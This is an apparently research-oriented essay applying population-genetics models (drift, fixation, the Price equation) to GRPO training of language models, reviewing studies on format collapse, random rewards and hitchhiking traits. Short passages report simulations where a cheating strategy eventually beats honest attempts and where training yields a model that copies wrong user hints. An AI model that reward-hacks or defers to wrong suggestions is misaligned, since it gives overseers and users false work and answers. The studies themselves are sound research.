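Ohta's theory predicts that small populations accumulate more slightly harmful mutations. *A Comparative Analysis of Long‐Term Effective Population Sizes Across Eukaryotes* tested this by comparing genetic variation that changes proteins with variation that does not. Across all species, the proportion of protein-changing variation was not significantly related to effective population size. The predicted relationship appeared only after the analysis accounted for whether species were sexual or asexual. Other differences between populations can evidently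 hide the effect of size, and other differences between training runs may likewise hide the effect of batch size.

### Noise from a finite number of rollouts

Rad and colleagues add a random term to their equation for GRPO to represent the finite sample of rollouts. This noise is separate from mistakes by the grader and would exist with a perfect one. For two types, its variance per update is proportional to

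η²·p(1−p)/G

where η is the step size and G is the number of rollouts. This has the form of Wright–Fisher variance, with G/η² taking the place of N.

However, the p(1−p) in this expression comes from the gradient with respect to the softmax inputs. The softmax multiplies a change in those inputs by p(1−p) to produce the change in probability. Rad and colleagues include this step when they calculate selection, which gives them the squared-frequency law, but they apply the noise directly to the probabilities.

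The corrected noise is easy to work out for a policy with one adjustable number, the habit's log-odds z. Let G be the total number of rollouts in the update, so that 16 prompts with eight responses each give G = 128, and assume the habit is equally common on all prompts. A rollout with advantage A changes z by (η/G)·A·(1−p) if it contains the habit and by −(η/G)·A·p if it doesn't. For a neutral habit, the advantages have an average of zero and a variance of one in both kinds of response. The variance of the whole update is therefore

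Var(Δz) = (η²/G)·[p·(1−p)² + (1−p)·p²] = η²·p(1−p)/G

The advantages in a group must add up to zero, so they are not independent. The result is still exact for any neutral habit if the standard deviation is calculated with the group size as the divisor and the scores within each group are not all equal.

For small steps, a change in z changes p by p(1−p) times as much, so

Var(Δp) = η²·[p(1−p)]³/G

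This noise shrinks much faster than Wright–Fisher noise as the frequency approaches 0 or 1. At a frequency of 1%, its standard deviation is about a hundredth of the value from the expression without the softmax step.

### Selection compared with noise

Under the plain gradient, selection changes p by ηg·[p(1−p)]² per update on average, where g is the standardised reward gap. Dividing this by the variance gives

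M/V = gG / (η·p(1−p))

This ratio is the counterpart of Nₑs. A Wright–Fisher population with the same noise would have an effective size of G/(η²·[p(1−p)]²), and multiplying that by the selection coefficient, ηg·p(1−p), gives the same ratio. With 128 rollouts, a step size of 0.1 and a habit at 50%, the effective size is about 205,000. In biology the effective size is usually smaller than the number of individuals, but here it is far larger than the number of rollouts because each update changes the policy only slightly instead of replacing it.

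The ratio leaves out the slight push towards 50% that noise in a softmax gives to frequencies. This push arises because equal random steps up and down in log-odds do not cancel in frequency. From 1%, adding one to the log-odds gives 2.7% and subtracting one gives 0.4%, which average 1.5%. For very small gaps, the push is as large as selection.

Working in log-odds takes care of the problem. The average change in z is ηg·p(1−p) and its variance is η²·p(1−p)/G, so 2M/V is 2gG/η at every frequency. If we call this constant κ, the chance that the log-odds rise by b before they fall by a is

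(1 − e^(−κa)) / (1 − e^(−κ(a+b)))

This is Kimura's formula with distances in log-odds instead of frequencies. It assumes that g is small and constant. When scores are bell-shaped, standardising them within groups of eight makes selection about a tenth weaker than calculated here. Larger groups reduce this error.

The table applies the formula to a habit that starts at 50%. The fifth column gives the chance that it reaches 99% before it falls to 1%.

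| Reward gap (g) | Rollouts (G) | Step size (η) | M/V at 50% | Chance of reaching 99% first | Average number of updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 128 | 0.1 | 512 | practically 100% | about 10,800 |
| 0.001 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 54% | about 7,600 |
| 0.001 | 1,024 | 0.01 | 410 | practically 100% | about 10.8 million |

Selection decides the outcome in the first row. In the second, the favoured habit wins little more than half the time, so the outcome is mostly chance. The third row has the same tiny gap as the second, but the larger batch and smaller steps make the favoured habit almost certain to win eventually.

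Batch size and step size help for different reasons. Over t updates, the effect of selection grows in proportion to t, and the typical effect of chance grows in proportion to √t. The two effects become equal after about 1/(G·g²·p(1−p)) updates, which is 3 updates in the first row, 500,000 in the second and 3,900 in the third. A larger batch makes this happen sooner. The step size doesn't change the number of updates needed, but it determines how far the habit's frequency has drifted by then. With large steps, the habit may already have reached 1% or 99% by luck.

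Small steps also slow selection, so a habit with a tiny gap may barely change in frequency before the run ends. In the third row, 10,000 updates would raise the habit only from 50% to about 50.6%. The habit the reward model prefers would become dominant if training continued long enough, but in practice it would stay close to its frequency after SFT.

### Chance in a run of ordinary length

Rad and colleagues' programming experiment used about 116 rollouts per update. If the one-number model holds, the rise in accuracy with a perfect grader implies a step size η of about 0.001.

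Under those conditions, selection would raise the log-odds of a habit at 50% with a reward gap of 0.04 by about 0.016 over the whole run, while chance would typically move them by 0.002. Both changes are too small to notice. A stylistic habit may well respond to training faster than programming skill does, which would mean a larger η. Because η multiplies both changes equally, selection would still be about eight times as strong as chance, provided the habit stayed near 50%.

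Selection is weaker relative to chance when a habit is rare. With the same gap, the effect of selection is only 1.6 times that of chance at a frequency of 1%, and half that of chance at 0.1%. This is consistent with the earlier ratio, which is highest for rare habits, because that ratio describes which side wins if training goes on indefinitely. In a run of fixed length, a rare habit appears in so few rollouts that its measured advantage is mostly luck, although the resulting changes are also small.

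In the experiment's neutral case, where J was zero, accuracy ended 0.6 points higher than it began. Rad and colleagues call this consistent with neutral drift. The one-number model predicts random movement of only about 0.01 percentage points, whereas the error from testing five runs on 594 problems could be as large as 0.6 points. The result confirms that accuracy changes little without selection, but the test was too imprecise to measure how strong drift is.

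Drift in a real network could be much stronger than the one-number model predicts, because the model omits a source of noise. A network produces all its responses with the same weights, so reinforcing one that scored well by luck may change how often an unrelated habit appears. Measuring this noise would take repeated runs that differ only in their random seed.

### Drift among equally correct answers

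Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) give drift a larger role in *The Reasoning–Creativity Trade-off*. In their model of GRPO, equally correct ways of solving a problem score the same, so their relative frequencies don't change on average. But batch noise shifts the frequencies at random until one or a few solutions dominate.

They assume Wright–Fisher noise in the probabilities themselves, with a strength that depends on step size divided by batch size. The prediction for rare solutions changes if the noise passes through the softmax. In a Wright–Fisher population, a neutral type at 1% has a 1.8% chance of reaching 50% before it falls to 0.1%, compared with 33% in the log-odds model. Either outcome could take a very long time. With 128 rollouts and a step size of 0.1, random drift needs on the order of a million updates to move a habit at 1% by one unit of log-odds.

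Their noise also continues when all answers in a group earn the same reward, whereas GRPO gets no learning signal from such a group. With a grader that only passes or fails answers, drift among correct solutions under GRPO would therefore stop once the wrong answers had disappeared. With finely graded scores, exact ties are rare, so drift continues even if the differences in score are meaningless.

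Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar simulated a policy choosing among twelve possible answers, eight of them correct. They counted a run as fixed when one answer had at least 75% of the probability and one cluster of similar answers had at least 90%. They report a median time to fixation of about 4,700 steps with batches of 16, while no run with batches of 64 had reached fixation by step 5,000.

Larger batches should slow drift, but this is weak evidence. Each setting had only five runs, and the reported median and both ends of its range are all 4,707, which suggests that only one run reached fixation. In addition, the paper's update for its theoretical version of GRPO gives every correct answer the same fitness without using the sampled batch, so it could not produce drift by itself.

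### Preferences that vary between prompts

A reward model may reward a habit on some prompts and penalise it on others, so the strength of selection depends on which prompts are in the batch. Kimura analysed the equivalent problem in genetics, where an advantage varies randomly from one generation to the next. He found that a type can have an advantage on average and still be lost from a very large population. In his example, the average advantage is a tenth of its variance, and a type that starts at 1% has only about a 3% chance of taking over.

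Let τ be the standard deviation of the reward gap across prompts, and let m be the number of responses per prompt. In training, for a habit with frequency p, the variance from the choice of prompts is p(1−p)·τ²·m times the variance from sampling responses. For a habit at 50% with τ = 0.5, this ratio is 0.5 with eight responses per prompt and 2 with 32. For a habit at 1%, the variance from the choice of prompts is negligible in both cases.

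A developer can reduce this noise by putting more prompts in each batch, but not by sampling more responses to the same prompts. The noise also matters less in a run that goes through a fixed set of prompts several times, because each prompt then has the same number of chances to influence the policy, and most of the fluctuation cancels over a complete pass.

### Habits that are never sampled

Training cannot reinforce a habit that never appears in a rollout, however strongly the reward model prefers it. A habit that occurs on average once in 100,000 responses has an 88% chance of never appearing in 12,800 responses, the number in each of Soubki and colleagues' runs.

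A policy's weights can preserve a habit that appears in none of its sampled responses, whereas a type that leaves no offspring in one generation of a Wright–Fisher population is gone for good. When no response in a group contains the habit, the group's advantages still add up to zero, so in the one-number model the habit's log-odds don't change. The habit's first appearance also has little effect. With 128 rollouts and a step size of 0.1, a single response with an advantage of 3 raises the log-odds by about 0.002.

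However, a habit whose frequency fell to exactly zero could not return. Rad and colleagues conclude that this kind of training can strengthen ways of reasoning a model already has but cannot create one with no initial probability. They connect this limit with earlier findings that such training mainly improves first-attempt accuracy, while the range of problems a model can solve given many attempts may shrink.

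A softmax with finite inputs gives every response a probability above zero, so a policy can approach fixation but never reach it. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar prove a similar result for the replicator equation without noise. If fitness differences are bounded, a type's frequency can fall no faster than exponentially, so it never reaches zero in finite time. In a run of ordinary length, though, a habit with a probability of one in a billion is practically the same as one with a probability of zero.

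Some sampling settings discard the least likely words at each step, so a habit that depends on one of those words has zero chance of appearing in the rollouts, even though the policy gives it a positive probability. Reward cannot reinforce the habit until some other change in the policy makes the word likely enough to be kept.

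## Why the commoner of two equally rewarded habits can win

In genetics, the ratio between two equally fit types stays the same except for random drift. The replicator equation also preserves the ratio between equally rewarded behaviors. Suppose a model has three ways of phrasing a correct answer, which make up 50%, 30% and 20% of its correct answers, and the reward model scores all three equally. Under the replicator equation, each update multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so the ratio stays at 5 to 3 to 2. But under the plain gradient, the most common phrasing's share of the correct answers keeps growing as long as the model still gives some lower-scoring answers.

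### The advantage of being common

If each type of response has its own number zᵢ in the softmax, the average update under the plain gradient is

Δzᵢ = η·pᵢ·Aᵢ

where pᵢ is the type's frequency and Aᵢ is its average advantage. As before, a rarely sampled type adds little. If types a and b have the same advantage A, the logarithm of their ratio changes by

Δ ln(p_a/p_b) = ηA(p_a − p_b)

When A is positive, the commoner type gains on the rarer one, which makes the next gain larger. With several equally rewarded types, let qᵢ be each type's share of those responses and P their total frequency. For small steps,

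Δqᵢ = ηAP·qᵢ(qᵢ − Σqⱼ²)

A phrasing's share grows if it is larger than the sum of the squares of all the shares. For shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, that sum is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, so the first phrasing's share grows and the other two shrink.

If every response earns the same reward, A is zero and none of this happens. With a grader that marks answers right or wrong, A is √((1−P)/P), which falls to zero as wrong answers disappear. The total shift therefore depends on how much the model improves. The table shows where the three phrasings end up if all wrong answers are of one type.

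| Rise in accuracy | First phrasing | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 99% | 64% | 23% | 13% |
| 50% to 99% | 79% | 14% | 7% |
| 10% to 99% | 91% | 6% | 3% |

The step size affects how long this takes but not the final shares. If there are many types of wrong answer, the policy needs more updates to abandon them, and the first phrasing ends up even further ahead. Rad and colleagues likewise find that, for any number of correct modes, the one with the highest initial probability eventually takes over when the grader is better than chance.

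A more common habit can still lose if its wording varies. Suppose 60% of correct answers show a habit with ten equally common wordings, and the other 40% contain one fixed phrase. The sum of squared shares is about 0.2, so the ten wordings, with shares of 0.06 each, all shrink, while the fixed phrase, with a share of 0.4, grows. Shared weights probably weaken this effect in a real network, but it could still give stock phrases an edge over more varied wording.

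### Simulated starting points

The research group Geodesic simulated this mechanism in a LessWrong post. The simulated policy chose among three actions, two with the same reward and one with a lower reward. When updates followed the exact gradient, whichever of the two higher-reward actions was more probable at the start came to dominate.

Geodesic also ran simulations with finite samples in which the two better actions started out equally likely. Chance differences in the first few samples put one of them ahead, and later updates enlarged its lead. The final policies varied more when batches were small and steps were large. The gradient tends to increase an early lead, whereas under drift alone the lead would persist or disappear at random.

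Geodesic concludes that training can exaggerate a trait that doesn't affect the reward. In the post's example, a model completes coding tasks equally well whether it feels happy or distressed. If it starts out mostly distressed, training could make it distressed even more often. The same could apply to motives. In another simulation, an "aligned" and a "misaligned" pattern of thought succeeded equally often on the training tasks, and the one that was more common at the start won. The runs looked identical during training, but the policies behaved differently on other tasks. These results depend on the third, ineffective option. Without it, the initial leaning would not change. Geodesic also says that toy models do not prove that language models behave this way.

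Which habit starts out more common can matter for a while even when the rewards differ. Geodesic gave a reward of 1 to a cheat that always worked and an average reward of 0.8 to honest attempts, since the model could solve only 80% of the tasks honestly. If 90% of the initial responses earn nothing, the formula above implies that honest attempts gain on cheating as long as they are at least 1.3 times as common. Once most responses are honest, their reward is barely above the average, while cheating still earns about 0.2 more than the average. Cheating therefore wins eventually, but if it has become very rare, the run may end first.

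### Predictions for different algorithms

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar predict that the loss of diversity among correct answers depends on the training algorithm. Besides GRPO, they analyse STaR, which fine-tunes a model on its own correct answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

| Algorithm | Average change in the ratio of two correct answers | Predicted outcome |
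|---|---|---|
| STaR | The commoner answer gains, in proportion to the difference in shares | One answer takes over |
| GRPO | None | Random drift, until one or a few answers dominate |
| DPO | The rarer answer gains | Correct answers become equally likely |

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar use a replicator equation, in which being common gives no advantage, so their prediction for GRPO conflicts with Rad and colleagues'. Under the plain gradient, GRPO would behave much like their version of STaR, except that the advantage of being common would fade as the wrong answers disappeared. Their prediction for STaR also depends on the update rule. A filter that keeps every correct answer leaves the correct answers in their original proportions, so a model that fitted the filtered set exactly would keep the same ratios.

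For DPO, making individual answers equally likely would not necessarily produce a balanced variety of ideas. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar point out that it shifts probability towards longer answers, presumably because there are many more possible long answers than short ones.

### Training that settles on one format

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch, so they knew all of the training data. It consisted of mathematical text and solved problems in three recognisable formats. The TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 datasets present solutions as code in different styles, while OpenMathInstruct2 uses ordinary language. They then rewarded the models for correct answers to primary-school mathematics problems, mostly using PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO.

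A 150-million-parameter model trained on all three formats wrote almost exclusively in the TinyGSM format within one pass through the problems. First-attempt accuracy rose, but late in training the model solved slightly fewer problems when given 64 attempts. With a reference penalty of 0.01 instead of 0.001, the model kept writing some answers in ordinary language and had about the same first-attempt accuracy.

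Usually the most accurate format won, but there were exceptions.

| Model and training data | Winning format | Commonest at the start? | Most accurate at the start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million, TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | TinyGSM | No (28%, against 62%) | Yes |
| 150 million, TinyGSM and eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | OpenMathInstruct1 | Yes | No |
| 1 billion, all three datasets | Ordinary language | No | No |

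The first case is consistent with the plain-gradient formula. Being common helps a format only if the format's average reward is above the policy's overall average. If its reward is below that average, being common makes the format decline faster.

The second case is harder to explain because the initial frequencies were similar to those in the first and TinyGSM was still more accurate. In the third, the winning format was initially neither common nor accurate. Zhao and colleagues suggest the larger model had more capacity to answer correctly in ordinary language. Accuracy within a format can improve during training, so the initial gap in reward may not last.

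These formats differed in accuracy, so comparing them does not test the case of equal rewards. A model trained only on TinyGSM is a closer example. At first it mixed single and double quotation marks around the comment that opens each program, but it settled on one kind during reinforcement learning. The choice of quotation mark should not affect whether the answer is correct. The shift could still be drift, or a side effect of another change that did earn reward.

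The differences between the algorithms also did not match Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's predictions. GRPO converged on one format, as PPO did, whereas expert iteration, a close relative of STaR, shifted only mildly. However, in each round of expert iteration, Zhao and colleagues removed duplicate answers and restarted from the original model, and both steps would limit how far a common format could spread.

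### Random rewards and code reasoning

When rewards are random, no type of response has an advantage on average, so neither update rule should change how often each type appears, on average. But *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) found that random rewards made a common habit more common.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, using GRPO with 16 responses per problem and no penalty for diverging from the reference model. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. Each run used a different reward.

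| What earned the reward | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's most frequent answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

The reported gain from random rewards varies. The Interconnects post *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, by one of the paper's co-authors, puts it at 15.8 points.

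Much of the improvement came with a change in style. Before training, 65.0% of the model's answers contained Python code, although the model had no way to run it. With random rewards, this rose to 95.6%. The original model was right in 60.9% of answers with code and 28.0% of those without. (One of the paper's tables gives 35.0% for answers without code, but only 28.0% fits the overall accuracy.) If accuracy within each style had stayed the same, the shift to code would have added about 10 points, or nearly half of the gain. Telling the model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training.

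Shao and colleagues attribute the shift to clipping, a rule in GRPO meant to limit how much the model changes in training on one batch of rollouts. These runs made eight updates per batch. Once a token (a word or part of a word) had become more than 20% more probable than when the rollouts were sampled, clipping stopped further reinforcement of it. A token that starts at a probability of 0.02 reaches this limit at 0.024, but one that starts at 0.85 never reaches it, because the limit would be 1.02 and a probability can't exceed 1. Random rewards push each token up and down equally on average, but clipping blocks some of the upward pushes on rare tokens and leaves the downward ones, so common tokens gain probability at the expense of rare ones.

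This is consistent with Rad and colleagues' finding that clipping hardly matters when steps are small, because they compared its effect with the effect of selection. Random rewards provide no selection, so even a weak bias from clipping could build up.

When Shao and colleagues disabled clipping, code reasoning and accuracy no longer rose reliably. But two of their three ways of disabling it also cut the number of updates to an eighth, which could explain why little changed. The third removed clipping from the program and made the runs erratic, with some improving by chance. Their paper's first version left the exact mechanism to future work, but the 2026 revision presents clipping as the explanation.

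Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the clipping explanation. They derive limits on the size of the clipping bias and argue that it provides no meaningful learning signal. They say clipping makes the policy less varied, but this alone does not make it more accurate. They also report gains from random rewards in the Llama and QwQ model families, whereas Shao and colleagues found that such rewards usually failed outside the Qwen family.

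Others suspect memorisation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the unreliable results to test problems in the models' training data, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that random rewards activate memorised shortcuts. Some of Shao and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. But on the 2025 problems, which were written after the models' training data ended, rewards that did not depend on the true answer changed accuracy by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

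These disagreements are mainly about why accuracy rose. But Chen and colleagues agree with Shao and colleagues that clipping concentrates a policy on what it already tends to write. Random rewards may therefore spread a common habit whether or not it is useful.

### When the reward favours the rarer option

A reward that favors the rarer of two habits can make even a nearly universal habit less common. OLMo2-7B-SFT, another model in Shao and colleagues' experiments, wrote code in 98.0% of its answers. It was right in 21.0% of the answers with code and 40.0% of those without. Rewarding correct answers made code less frequent, but rewarding the answer's format or giving random rewards did not.

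Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, tested this conflict between familiarity and reward in small models, most with 10.7 million parameters. They trained the models from scratch on nine million puzzle games. In a typical game, a key opens a chest four times in five, but occasionally the lock has changed and only a hammer works. If the chance of a changed lock is 5%, the key is still the better choice after one failure, but the hammer is better after two.

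Reinforcement learning lowered the probability of choosing the hammer from 22% to 10% after one failure and raised it from 56% to 77% after two. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues conclude that training moves a model towards the better action rather than the familiar one. But the better tool was already the more common choice before training at both decisions, so the averages alone cannot separate the effect of reward from that of frequency.

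The experiments with rare switching are a better test. When only one in 23 decisions after two failures in the original games was a switch to the hammer, nine of ten runs with groups of 4 or 16 responses learned to switch. When the rate was one in 232 or lower, none of 90 runs learned to switch, and the hammer's probability fell by a quarter to a half. The policy rarely tried the hammer in these 90 runs, and rewards for using the key in other situations probably also made the key more likely after two failures.

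More training often overcame this. With four or eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch at the one-in-232 level. The best predictor of whether a run would learn it was the expected number of groups in which at least one response used the hammer and won, calculated from the model before training. About 35 such groups gave a run an even chance of learning to switch. By the paper's estimate, a switch ten times rarer still would need about ten times as much training again, which matches the proportion given by the squared-frequency law.

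The rewards in this game differed considerably, since after two failures the hammer succeeds 57% of the time and the key about 34%. Reward models' stylistic preferences are often much smaller, so a more common phrasing can win even when the reward model slightly prefers another. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point and a wrong one scores 0. Two phrasings make up 60% and 40% of the correct answers, and the reward model adds a small bonus for the rarer one. Under the plain gradient, the rarer phrasing gains on the other only if the bonus exceeds the amount in the table.

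| Accuracy | Smallest bonus that favours the rarer phrasing |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.44 |
| 50% | 0.23 |
| 90% | 0.04 |
| 99% | 0.004 |

Under the replicator rule, any positive bonus for the rarer phrasing would be enough to make it gain on the more common one from the first update. Under the plain gradient, a slight bonus has little effect while the model is still learning the task, so the more common phrasing keeps gaining. If the bonus were negligible, the rarer phrasing would fall from 40% to about 8% of correct answers as accuracy rose from 10% to 99%. Reversing the decline at that point would take a bonus of about 0.06, roughly 15 times what would be needed if the phrasing still had a 40% share.

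## Habits that rise without being rewarded themselves

A habit can spread even if adding it to a response doesn't change the reward model's score. If correct answers contain a certain phrase more often than wrong ones do, training that rewards correctness will make the phrase more common too. Similarly, a gene variant can spread because it lies close to a favoured one on the same chromosome, which geneticists call *hitchhiking*. Soubki and colleagues use the word for any trait of a language model that the reward does not explicitly target, but that rises or falls as training shifts probability between responses. They measure it with an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe changes in gene frequency.

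### The Price equation for a policy

Let h be the amount of a habit in a response. For a phrase, h is 1 if the response contains it and 0 if it doesn't, but h can also be graded. Let T be the average of h over the policy's responses, which for a phrase is its frequency p. An update multiplies the probability of each response by a weight, w. E and E′ are averages over the policy before and after the update. Δh is the change in h for one fixed response, from h to h′.

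| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| ΔT = E′[h′] − E[h] | This is the change in the average |
| = E[w·h′] − E[h] | Averaging over the new policy is the same as averaging over the old one with each response weighted by w |
| = E[w·h] − E[h] + E[w·Δh] | h′ equals h + Δh |
| = Cov(w, h) + E[w·Δh] | The weights average 1, so E[h] equals E[w]·E[h] |

The second line holds as long as the update gives no probability to responses that previously had none. In the last line, the covariance is the *selection* term, which is positive when responses with more of the habit gain probability, and the other term is *transmission*. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives the same result for living things, where w is the share of offspring descended from a given parent, divided by that parent's share of its own generation.

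Transmission is zero when each response keeps its habit score. A response's score for a phrase doesn't change, so any change in the phrase's frequency comes from selection. Transmission can matter for traits inside the network, because an update may change their scores. It would also matter if a language model scored the habit and the researchers replaced that model partway through the run.

For a habit that is either present or absent, the selection term equals p(1−p)(W₁ − W₀), where W₁ and W₀ are the average weights of responses with and without the habit. The same two averages give the selection coefficient, ln(W₁/W₀). The selection term doesn't depend on why W₁ is larger than W₀, so a phrase with the same average weights spreads equally fast whether the reward model prefers it or it merely tends to appear in correct answers.

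### Four responses worked by hand

Suppose a policy has four possible responses to a problem, and the grader rewards only correctness. One update multiplies the probability of each correct response by 1.10 and that of each wrong response by 0.85.

| Response | Contains the phrase | Correct | Before | Weight | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | 40% | 1.10 | 44% |
| 2 | yes | no | 10% | 0.85 | 8.5% |
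| 3 | no | yes | 20% | 1.10 | 22% |
| 4 | no | no | 30% | 0.85 | 25.5% |

The average of w·h is 0.40 × 1.10 + 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.525. The average weight is 1 and the phrase's frequency is 0.5, so the covariance is 0.525 − 0.5 = 0.025. The phrase rises from 50% to 52.5% of responses, which matches the last column.

Responses with the phrase are right 80% of the time and the others 40% of the time, so selection for the phrase is strong. The standardised reward gap is about 0.8, compared with about 0.04 if a grader passed 52% of responses with a phrase and 50% of those without it. A phrase that doesn't affect the grade can therefore spread much faster than one that slightly raises it.

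Hitchhiking has a limit in this example, however. The phrase appears in two thirds of correct answers both before and after the update, so if every update works the same way, it will level off at 67% of responses when all the answers are correct. Under the plain gradient it would go somewhat higher, because when two responses are equally rewarded, the more common one increases by a larger proportion.

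Suppose h is an internal measurement, and the update lowers its value for Response 1 from 1 to 0.9. Selection still contributes +0.025, but transmission contributes 0.44 × (−0.1) = −0.044. The average of h falls by 0.019 even though training favours responses with high h.

### A trait outside the reward

Soubki and colleagues first tested hitchhiking in a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each. They gave each prompt-action pair a hidden quality score, drawn from a bell curve, and a higher score made a reward more likely. They also marked some pairs as having a trait. The trait was not used to calculate the reward, but they could make it more or less common among high-quality actions.

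The policy then trained with GRPO for 2,000 updates. The rewards were the same in every setting, and only the trait's frequency and its correlation with quality varied. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

In this experiment the Price equation reproduced the trait's course exactly, as it had to, because the program could add up all 8,192 pairs and no trait score ever changed. The useful evidence is that correlation alone determined whether the trait rose or fell. The experiment also indicates how many responses a researcher would need to sample. With at least 64 sampled pairs per update, the estimated total change ended within about half a percentage point of the true change. Smaller samples gave errors of up to 2.4 points.

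### Learning to follow hints

The second experiment used a language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and four-option arithmetic questions such as (36 + 22) × 6. Each prompt included a user's suggested answer. Soubki and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, but varied how often the suggestion was correct. They chose wrong suggestions at random from the three incorrect options. They did three training runs at each level of suggestion accuracy and three without suggestions, each lasting 100 updates.

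The researchers measured a hint's influence by changing which wrong answer it suggested on the same 512 questions. The measure is 0 if the hint makes no difference and 1 if the model always copies it. The table compares the results with the accuracy of two simple strategies.

| Hints correct in training | Accuracy if the model always takes the hint | Accuracy if it guesses among the other three options | Influence of wrong hints after training |
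|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 30% | Near zero |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | Near zero |
| 50% | 50% | 17% | Nearly total |
| 75% | 75% | 8% | Nearly total |
| 90% | 90% | 3% | Nearly total |

A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time. A hint that is right 25% of the time carries no information, because each option is equally likely to be correct whatever the hint. A hint that is right 50% of the time is twice as accurate as guessing. The model must switch from ignoring hints to copying them somewhere between these two levels, but no run tested that range.

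The hint accuracy at which copying starts to spread probably depends on how well the model can do the arithmetic. Copying increases reward only if the hint is right more often than the model's own answer would be. The model was very small, and its responses were limited to 16 tokens, which left almost no room for working. Copying spread when the hint was right 50% of the time, which suggests that the model's own answers were right less than half of the time, at least early in training.

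A hint that is right only 10% of the time still carries information, because the model could guess better by avoiding the suggested option. A model that always avoided that option would score about −0.33 on the measure of influence. Scores ended near zero in these runs, so the model apparently did not learn this strategy, perhaps because it raises accuracy by only five percentage points over guessing.

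The grader made no mistakes in this experiment and never rewarded agreement itself, but training with useful hints produced models that almost always copied wrong ones. The sum of the selection terms, averaged over the three runs, was within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition. The equation predicts this close match, which confirms that about a thousand sampled responses per version of the prompt were enough to track the change.

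### Features inside the network

In their third experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked traits that are not visible in the text. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The one they chose has 32,768 features for the thirteenth of the 24 layers in Qwen3.5-2B-Base. They trained that model for 20 updates on GSM8K, a set of primary-school math problems, again rewarding only correct answers.

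Before training, they picked the five features most positively correlated with correctness, the five most negatively correlated, and five with almost no correlation. A response's score for a feature was the feature's highest activation anywhere in the response. On separate questions, the positive correlations were about 0.22 to 0.25, and the negative ones were about −0.34 to −0.37.

Features that started with a positive correlation generally became more active, and those with a negative correlation became less active. Most of this change happened in the first three to five updates, although accuracy on the training problems continued to rise afterward. The early changes may have had more to do with format than with arithmetic. The grader used the last "Answer:" in the response, so a base model that solved the problem and then wrote another problem could lose its reward. Learning to stop after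 the first solution would raise accuracy quickly and might account for some of the feature changes.

For the ten correlated features, the predicted and measured changes per update had a correlation of 0.98, with a slope of 1.02. A close match was to be expected, because the prediction used the updated model's probabilities for the sampled responses. Transmission was also zero, because training left the measured layer and all earlier ones unchanged. With unlimited samples, the correlation would therefore have been exactly 1. The result shows that 512 responses are enough for an accurate estimate, but not that anyone could have predicted the changes before the update.

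The researchers also repeated the training with all layers free to change. The average size of transmission's effect was then 55% of the average observed change for the five positively correlated features and 2% for the five negatively correlated ones.

The average activation of feature 27505 fell during the first three updates even though selection favoured it. In one run, selection contributed +0.097 and transmission −0.143, for a total of −0.046. The other two runs had similar results. Someone watching only this average would have concluded that training was selecting against the feature, although responses that activated it strongly were becoming more probable.

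Large updates make this kind of estimate unreliable. Over those first three updates, a few responses had such large weights that the sample of 512 was only as informative as 6 to 12 equally weighted ones. Soubki and colleagues therefore checked the result by sampling new responses from both versions of the model and scoring them directly, which gave the figures above.

### Cause and correlate

Habits spread for two different reasons in these experiments. In the table of prompts and actions, the trait only accompanied the quality that earned the reward. Following hints, however, helped the model earn the reward, because copying a hint that is usually right usually produces a right answer. Soubki and colleagues call both hitchhiking, since the reward targeted neither habit. A habit can also spread because the scorer rewards it directly, as OpenAI's playful-style reward did with goblins.

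The covariance in the Price equation can be positive for any of these reasons. *Evolutionary game theory of continuous traits from a causal perspective* describes the general case, in which a hidden factor raises both a trait and fitness, so the two are correlated even though altering the trait does nothing to fitness. Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, therefore argue that the equation's terms have a causal meaning only under additional assumptions about what causes what. Glymour (2026), in *The Price Equation and Causal Interpretation*, criticises their account for setting aside hidden common causes, which can make the effects impossible to estimate.

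Researchers who train language models have an advantage over most biologists because they can alter a response and score it again. Two such interventions distinguish habits that are rewarded themselves from habits that are not.

| Relation of the habit to the reward | Insert the habit into a finished response | Make the model adopt the habit before it answers |
|---|---|---|
| The scorer rewards it | Score rises | Score rises |
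| It helps the model earn the reward | No change | Score rises |
| It accompanies what earns the reward | No change | No change |

Adding Python code to a finished solution would not change its score from a grader that checks only the final answer. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B became more accurate when Shao and colleagues told it to start with Python, which suggests that writing code helped it find the answer. This is not certain, because the instruction may also have changed the model's reasoning in other ways.

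An experiment on long-tailed widowbirds shows why controls are needed to identify a hitchhiking trait, a sign of fitness that does not itself increase the number of descendants. In *Female choice selects for extreme tail length in a widowbird*, Andersson (1982) found that males with artificially lengthened tails had more mating success than males with normal or shortened ones. The females were responding to the tail itself, so the tail, which Soubki and colleagues use as their opening example of a hitchhiking trait, is closer to a habit that the reward model scores directly.

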